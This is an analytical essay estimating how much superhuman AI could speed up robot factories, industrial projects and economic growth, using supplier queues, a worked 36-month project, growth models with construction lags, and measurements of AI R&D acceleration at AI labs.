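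The forecast time could still be long enough to build the first robot factories, since a rich buyer can pay to move up the queue. Suppose the 20 factories needed to make a total of ten million humanoids a year each draw 100 megawatts. Together they would need 2 gigawatts, a tenth of the gas turbine capacity GE Vernova makes in a year. Robot makers could outbid some data centers for those turbines, and the data centers would wait longer. Paying more stops shortening the wait once the robot economy, with its mines and steel mills, becomes the largest customer.

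### What AI could change

AI could help most quickly by designing around scarce parts. A robot on wheels needs no knees or ankles, and Denain and Rivière mention that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, using better software instead of a complicated hand. Each redesign helps only until another part runs short. If engineers halved the number of planetary and cycloidal reducers in each humanoid, the production ceiling would rise from 500,000 to a million humanoids a year, at which point strain wave reducers would become the limit.

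Transformers offer more room for standardization because utilities order so many different kinds. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026), reports that manufacturers build an average of about 1.3 large transformers per design and that distribution transformers come in more than 80,000 configurations. If many sites could use the same design, manufacturers could build units in advance and ship them from stock. The department has chosen nine projects on transformer designs, including more flexible and modular ones. AI could draw up a standard range in days, but buyers would have to agree to it. Officials, utilities and manufacturers met through most of 2024 to discuss simpler specifications, and by April 2026 they had reached a pilot with a few volunteer utilities.

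Substitute materials are harder to judge. Engineers already know how to wind transformers with aluminum instead of copper, and Binder estimates that aluminum transformers are about 1.3 times as large and heavy. The Department of Energy is developing replacements for the special steel in transformer cores. A new steel, like a new robot joint, would need long tests of how it ages. Noble similarly warns that bringing in new suppliers of castings and heat-resistant coatings for turbines too quickly could shorten the life of the parts.

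There is less evidence that better scheduling would help much. AI could move turbine slots from stalled projects to ones that are ready to build, which would get more turbines into use without raising output. It could also run the factories better. If GE Vernova raised its output by the 12% that Binder estimates for a typical manufacturing industry, then held it constant, its wait would fall from 5.8 years to 5.2.

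Construction could speed up much more. American construction crews work about 40 hours a week, so robots building around the clock, as Todd expects, would work 4.2 times as many hours. Suppose a factory takes 12 months to build, and crew hours limit nine of them while curing concrete and late deliveries take up the other three. Robots would finish it in about five months, 2.3 times as fast. People built the Shanghai car plant in about a third of the usual Western time, so robots would gain less over the fastest Chinese builders than over Western ones.

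Faster construction would shorten supplier queues only gradually. If the example supplier with 300 orders opened its second plant after eight months instead of two years, its backlog at that point would be 333 machines instead of 400, and a new customer would wait 20 months instead of 24. If robots built five extra plants in those eight months instead of one, the wait would fall to less than seven months. In this example, building many plants at once therefore shortens the wait more than building each one quickly, as long as the supplier can get enough steel and bushings for all of them.

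## How the partial speedups combine

AI might make a single design calculation more than a hundred times faster but barely shorten the wait for an electrical transformer. An example project shows the overall speedup that results from such uneven gains.

### A 36-month project

Suppose a company takes 36 months to bring a new robot from specification to full output. Design takes 10 months, prototypes 8, tests and approval 6, construction and equipment 8, and production ramp-up 4. Each stage starts when the previous one ends. These durations and the results that follow from them are illustrative.

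If AI does the design 100 times as fast and nothing else changes, ten months of design shrink to three days. The project still takes 26.1 months, so it is only 1.4 times as fast as before.

The rest of the gain must come from the more physical stages. In the earlier prototype example, raising each build's chance of passing from 20% to 80% cut the stage to a quarter of its length. Faster paperwork and no official waiting roughly doubled the speed of certification, and Binder's record times would make most industrial steps about three times as fast. The factor of 3 for ramp-up is a guess. Comparisons with skilled engineers support a factor of 1 to 2 for machine trials, but AI could also tune many machines at once. With factors of 4, 2, 3 and 3 for these four stages, the project takes 9.1 months, about a quarter of the original time.

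The table compares this middle case with a cautious and a generous one. It gives the months each stage takes, with the speedup factor in brackets.

| Stage | Without AI | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 | 4.0 (2.5) | 0.1 (100) | 0.1 (100) |
| Prototypes | 8 | 4.0 (2) | 2.0 (4) | 1.2 (6.7) |
| Tests and approval | 6 | 4.0 (1.5) | 3.0 (2) | 0.6 (10) |
| Construction and equipment | 8 | 6.4 (1.25) | 2.7 (3) | 2.0 (4) |
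| Ramp-up | 4 | 2.0 (2) | 1.3 (3) | 0.4 (10) |
| Whole project | 36 | 20.4 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Overall speedup | 1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 8.4 |

In the cautious case, the robot is so new that engineers have no surrogate model for it, and the company waits as long for suppliers as it would today. In the generous case, which would take a lot of luck, every prototype works the first time, engineers can predict wear from a tenth of a full test, and robot crews build around the clock without waiting for deliveries. This case also depends on the ramp-up having been slow mainly because the company had too few engineers. Even then, the project is less than ten times as fast.

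A tenfold speedup would require finishing everything in 3.6 months. In the middle case, tests and approval take three of those months, which would leave 18 days for design, prototypes, construction and ramp-up. A hundredfold speedup would require finishing everything in 11 days, but making and testing a single prototype took nine weeks in the earlier example.

Once design is fast, making it even faster saves almost no time. In the middle case, speeding up design by a factor of 200 instead of 100 saves a day and a half, whereas speeding up tests by a factor of 4 instead of 2 saves a month and a half and raises the overall speedup to 4.7. The evidence doesn't support a factor as high as 100 for a whole design stage, but this matters little because a factor of 10 would still make the project 3.6 times as fast.

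The original durations matter more. A product that is hard to design but easy to build might take 20 months of design, 6 of prototypes, 3 of tests, 5 of construction and 2 of ramp-up. The middle-case factors make that project 6.5 times as fast. A heavy plant might take 4 months of design, 4 of prototypes, 6 of tests, 16 of construction and 6 of ramp-up, and the same factors make that project only 3.2 times as fast.

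### Stages that overlap

Now suppose the stages overlap. The company orders machines and starts building as soon as the design is ready, while it makes and tests prototypes. Making and then testing the prototypes takes 14 months in total, and the 8 months of construction fit within that time. The project then takes 28 months without AI and 6.4 months with the middle-case factors, a speedup of 4.4.

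Overlap can also keep a slow task from delaying the project until AI speeds up the others. In the 28-month schedule, the machines could arrive six months late without delaying the robot, but after the speedup that margin shrinks to about two months. If supplier queues held the speedup in construction to the cautious factor of 1.25, construction would take 6.4 months, longer than the 5 months of prototypes and tests. Construction would then be on the critical path, and the overall speedup would fall to 3.6.

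A company could save time by starting production before its endurance tests end. This schedule takes 22 months without AI and 4.1 months with it, a speedup of 5.4. Comparing those 4.1 months with the original 36 would give a speedup of 8.8, but part of that would come from the riskier schedule, which human managers could also choose.

### How much faster the best carmakers are

Carmakers provide a rough check because they repeatedly bring complicated machines into mass production. By common industry estimates, Chinese electric carmakers develop a new model in about 20 months, while established Western carmakers have typically taken about 40. The Chinese companies run more stages in parallel, reuse platforms, work closely with nearby suppliers, and fix more of the software after the car is on sale. Renault's 100-week development of the Twingo and Volkswagen's goal of 30 to 36 months suggest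 that Western companies can close much of the gap.

This twofold difference shows how much time a slow company can save without superhuman AI. The middle case assumes a larger speedup, cutting design, prototypes and tests in the illustrative project from 24 months to 5.1. A humanoid is smaller than a car and needs no crash tests, but its joints and hands are much less familiar, so there is no obvious reason it should take only a quarter as long to develop as a Chinese car.

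A fast company would also gain less from AI. Suppose it already completes design, prototypes and tests in half the time, so the whole project takes 24 months. Its builders also work at close to record speed, so AI makes construction only 1.5 times as fast. With the other middle-case factors unchanged, the project takes 9.2 months, a speedup of 2.6. It finishes about as early as in the middle case, but less of the time saved is due to AI.

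### What has happened in AI research

AI companies have handed more of their engineering work to AI than manufacturers have, and most of that work is digital. But their experiments still take computing time and people still make many of the decisions, so AI research is a useful test of how a large speedup in one task affects the whole process.

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised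 if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

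Outsiders can't fully check this result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. The estimate is also about the growth rate of test scores, so it doesn't show that any single project finished in half the time.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of the research. AI already wrote most of the company's production code, but the news site Decrypt reported that month that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

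A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. It also reports that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming that the process runs without people.

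Both statements can be true, because AI can be a major factor in better models and faster releases without raising the long-run pace of progress enough to count as significant in the October report. Kavukcuoglu gave no speedup factor, and four variants of one model family in five weeks are weak evidence of one. Things may also have changed since the October report. METR's estimate is the better guide to the size of the speedup, since it comes from outsiders with access to the data.

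The gap between code and progress makes sense if coding is only part of the work. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly reasons that if programmers used to spend half their time on tasks other than coding, and nobody can skip those tasks, even instant coding can at most double the amount of finished code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model. One reader described a similar effect at work, where a team could test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

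Today's models are not superhuman at every kind of engineering work, so a speedup of 1 to 2 times is not an upper limit for AI research, let alone for robots. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes METR's finding that no visible bottleneck or strong diminishing returns would prevent further acceleration. The two companies are better evidence of how partial speedups combine than of any upper limit. AI can take over most of the coding in an almost entirely digital industry, and the overall pace may still be anywhere from unchanged to doubled.

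### From a faster project to faster growth

In the middle case, the first robot factory reaches full output 27 months sooner. If output then doubles every year, this head start means almost five times as many robots on any later date, but it doesn't raise the growth rate.

Later factories repeat only construction and ramp-up, which take 12 months without AI and 4 months with the middle-case factors. How much this speedup raises the growth rate depends on how productive the factories are once they run.

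A simple model makes the relation precise. Suppose a stock of capital *K* produces new capital at a rate *r* per year, and the economy reinvests everything. With no delay, the stock would grow at the rate *r*. But if new capital starts working only after a lag *T*, today's additions come from what the stock produced a time *T* ago:

K′(t) = r · K(t − T)

If the stock grows steadily at a rate *g*, then K(t) is proportional to e^(gt), and substituting this gives

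g = r · e^(−gT)

The unknown *g* appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer solves it by trying values until the two sides match. The doubling time is 0.693/*g*. For *r* = 0.79 a year, a one-year lag gives a growth rate of 0.49. Cutting the lag to a tenth of a year, about five weeks, raises the growth rate to 0.73, which is 1.5 times as fast. Cutting the lag tenfold again, to less than four days, raises the growth rate only to 0.78, about 7% more.

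The next table shows doubling times in months, including cases where better designs raise *r*.

| Growth rate before lags (*r*) | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 0.1 years | Lag of 0.01 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 a year | 17.1 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| 1.58 a year | 11.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 7.9 a year | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Doubling *r* while keeping a one-year lag shortens the doubling time to 11.1 months, which is slightly shorter than a tenfold cut in the lag would make it. Engineers can raise *r* by designing machines that produce more or that take less material and work to build. Over many generations of factories, these improvements matter more than finishing each design sooner.

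Lags matter more as *r* rises, so fast construction is most valuable in an economy that already has very productive machines. When *r* is 7.9 a year, a one-year lag would hold growth to about a fifth of its rate without the lag, and cutting the lag tenfold would triple the growth rate.

For the copied factories in the worked project, the average lag is shorter than the construction time. The company pays for the building and machines gradually over eight months, so the average time between payment and the end of construction is four months. During the four-month ramp-up, the plant runs at perhaps half of its capacity on average, which adds the equivalent of two months. The lag is therefore six months, or two months if AI makes construction and ramp-up three times as fast. At *r* = 0.79, this shortens the doubling time from 14.1 months to 11.8, which raises the growth rate by a factor of only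 1.2.

### What input-output tables imply about *r*

The value of 0.79 comes from Binder's series. Binder starts with the American input-output tables for 2017, adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and then replaces the workers with robots and computers.

Let *x* be the list of what every industry produces in a year. The table *A* gives the inputs that each unit of output uses up, *D* the replacement of worn-out capital, and *B* the capital that each unit requires. If the economy consumes nothing and every industry grows at the rate *g*, then output has exactly three uses:

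x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The highest possible growth rate is the largest *g* for which this equation has a solution without negative outputs. Suppose an economy's only good is machines. It makes 100 a year, uses up 30 of them as inputs, needs 10 to replace worn-out ones, and requires a stock of 80 to produce that output. The other 60 can enlarge the stock, so it grows at a rate of 60/80, or 0.75 a year. The full calculation does the same for 398 industries at once and also finds the mix of industries that grows fastest.

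The calculated growth rate is 0.79 a year if plants run as intensively as they could in a national emergency. Allowing for construction lags and costlier mining lowers it to 0.59, a doubling time of 14 months. Binder finds that the economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half of its output. Making robots and computing power ten times as expensive has little effect, because they are a small part of the capital the economy needs.

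The first few doublings don't require complete automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people released from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is the same arithmetic as for partial speedups, but here the limit of 20 applies to the size of the economy, which leaves a lot of room for early growth.

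Today's economy can't grow this fast at first because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In Binder's model of the transition, energy output takes about four years to double the first time and about two years the second. Tearing down unneeded shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most. Converted car plants could therefore supply the first robots quickly, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for electricity much.

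Binder then asks how fast the economy could grow if engineers chose production methods to suit cheap robot labor. The calculation allows only methods that exist or that companies have used in the past.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017, with lags cut to the fastest demonstrated times | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same without offices, driver's cabs and other things that only people need | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
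| Also with better-run plants, shorter-lived equipment and more robot labor per machine | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| With the cheapest methods from 1947 to 2017 for goods that are comparable | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

Binder's central range is four to eight months. The old methods help because companies have spent decades replacing workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers per ton than a modern one but less equipment, which is a good trade when robots are cheap. Short-lived equipment also helps. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine is a negligible part of the economy for most of its life.

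With 2017 methods, faster construction alone could increase growth only a little further. Removing every remaining lag would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.79, while changing the methods more than doubles it.

### How reliable the growth estimates are

The one-year doubling time has the strongest data behind it, because companies produced goods with those inputs in 2017. The faster estimates depend on several much weaker numbers. For the upper ends of the last two ranges in the table, the AI model Claude estimated how much less material engineers could use in each type of capital if they accepted a shorter life. No measurements support these estimates. Binder considers the individual figures rough but expects the total to be more reliable, because most of the important equipment has a core that engineers can't shrink. Leaving out Claude's estimates lowers the combined growth rate from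 1.41 to 1.28, so they don't account for most of the gain.

The assumption about robot labor is also shaky, because economists have measured how companies respond to small changes in wages, while Binder's robots and computers do the work for about 8% of what it costs now. Comparisons with old production methods are strongest for goods such as aluminum and electricity, which have hardly changed. For many machines, Binder has to compare inflation-adjusted sales, even though products such as machine tools changed between 1987 and 2017.

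Fuel is a larger concern. According to Binder, cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years to double. Readers of the series raised chips as another possible limit. One accepted that chip factories are a small part of total capital but doubted that such a complicated industry could double every year for several years, however much money it received. That objection is hard to dismiss because the tables show how much equipment chipmakers have, not how difficult it would be to make more. The supplier queues for lithography machines also support the objection.

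Binder's fastest figure, a doubling time of weeks, is an upper bound on how fast energy production alone could grow. It assumes decades of engineering advances and a solar power system that no company has built. The panels need to last only one year instead of 25, so they can be thin, because most of a normal panel's material is there to help it survive decades outdoors. A system with storage that sends power 1,000 kilometers would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. With factories and processing delays included, the system could double in 16 days at best. Across Binder's four designs, with up to 12 days of transport at each step, the fastest doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

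The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. More importantly, a robot economy has to reproduce more than its energy supply. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, whose supply chains are longer. Prototypes, wear tests and ramp-up take the most time for those products, so the doubling time of weeks should not serve as a forecast for robot factories.

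### Removing steps instead of hurrying them

The worked project assumes that superhuman AI goes through the same stages as a human company, only faster. If AI can skip some of the stages, the total speedup of about 4 could be far too low. Engineers have done this before, as when Tesla eliminated many welding steps by replacing about 70 parts in the rear underbody of its Model Y with one or two large castings, although it first had to buy enormous casting machines and develop the molds.

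Binder gives a more general reason to expect this. Factories need dexterous workers because people designed every process around human hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a drill and pull a trigger if the drill is part of its arm, so for some jobs an AI could avoid the hard problem of building a durable hand. Todd's and Forethought's timings would then be for the wrong kind of robot, since they assume humanoids.

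A reader of Forethought's note argued that no physical law requires a solar panel to take a year to repay its energy, since duckweed can double in a few days. But plants don't produce electricity or the rigid structures that an industrial economy needs. A commenter on Binder's series suggested making the machines smaller. Many machining processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size, because the tools travel shorter distances. The commenter listed ovens and electric motors as exceptions, and robots need a lot of motors. The commenter roughly estimated that a miniature machine shop could double in five weeks. Its products would have less than a hundredth of the normal mass, though, so the small machines would have to build larger ones before they could make anything of ordinary size.

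Skipping steps could make the worked project ten times faster. Suppose AI designs the new robot around joints that have already passed their wear tests, so prototypes take one month and the remaining tests take another. The company installs standard machines from stock in an existing building, which takes a month, and copies most of the settings from an earlier line, which cuts ramp-up to two weeks. With three days of design, the total is 3.6 months, a tenth of the original 36.

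However, a human company that reused so much would not need 36 months either. If it needed 15, the speedup from AI would again be about 4. Reuse also gives up some of the improvements that superhuman engineering is supposed to provide, since a robot built with existing joints doesn't get better ones. And a step that looks unnecessary may have been there to catch mistakes. Porsche, for example, kept its endurance tests even though it had good simulations.

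The case for removing steps is stronger for growth than for the duration of a single project. Robots don't need offices or driver's cabs, and leaving them out raises Binder's growth rate by almost a third without any new invention. A new design can be worth a long delay for the same reason. With *r* = 0.79 and a two-month lag at each new factory, the economy grows at 0.70 a year. A redesign that raised *r* by 20% would make it grow faster as long as the average lag stayed below about five months.
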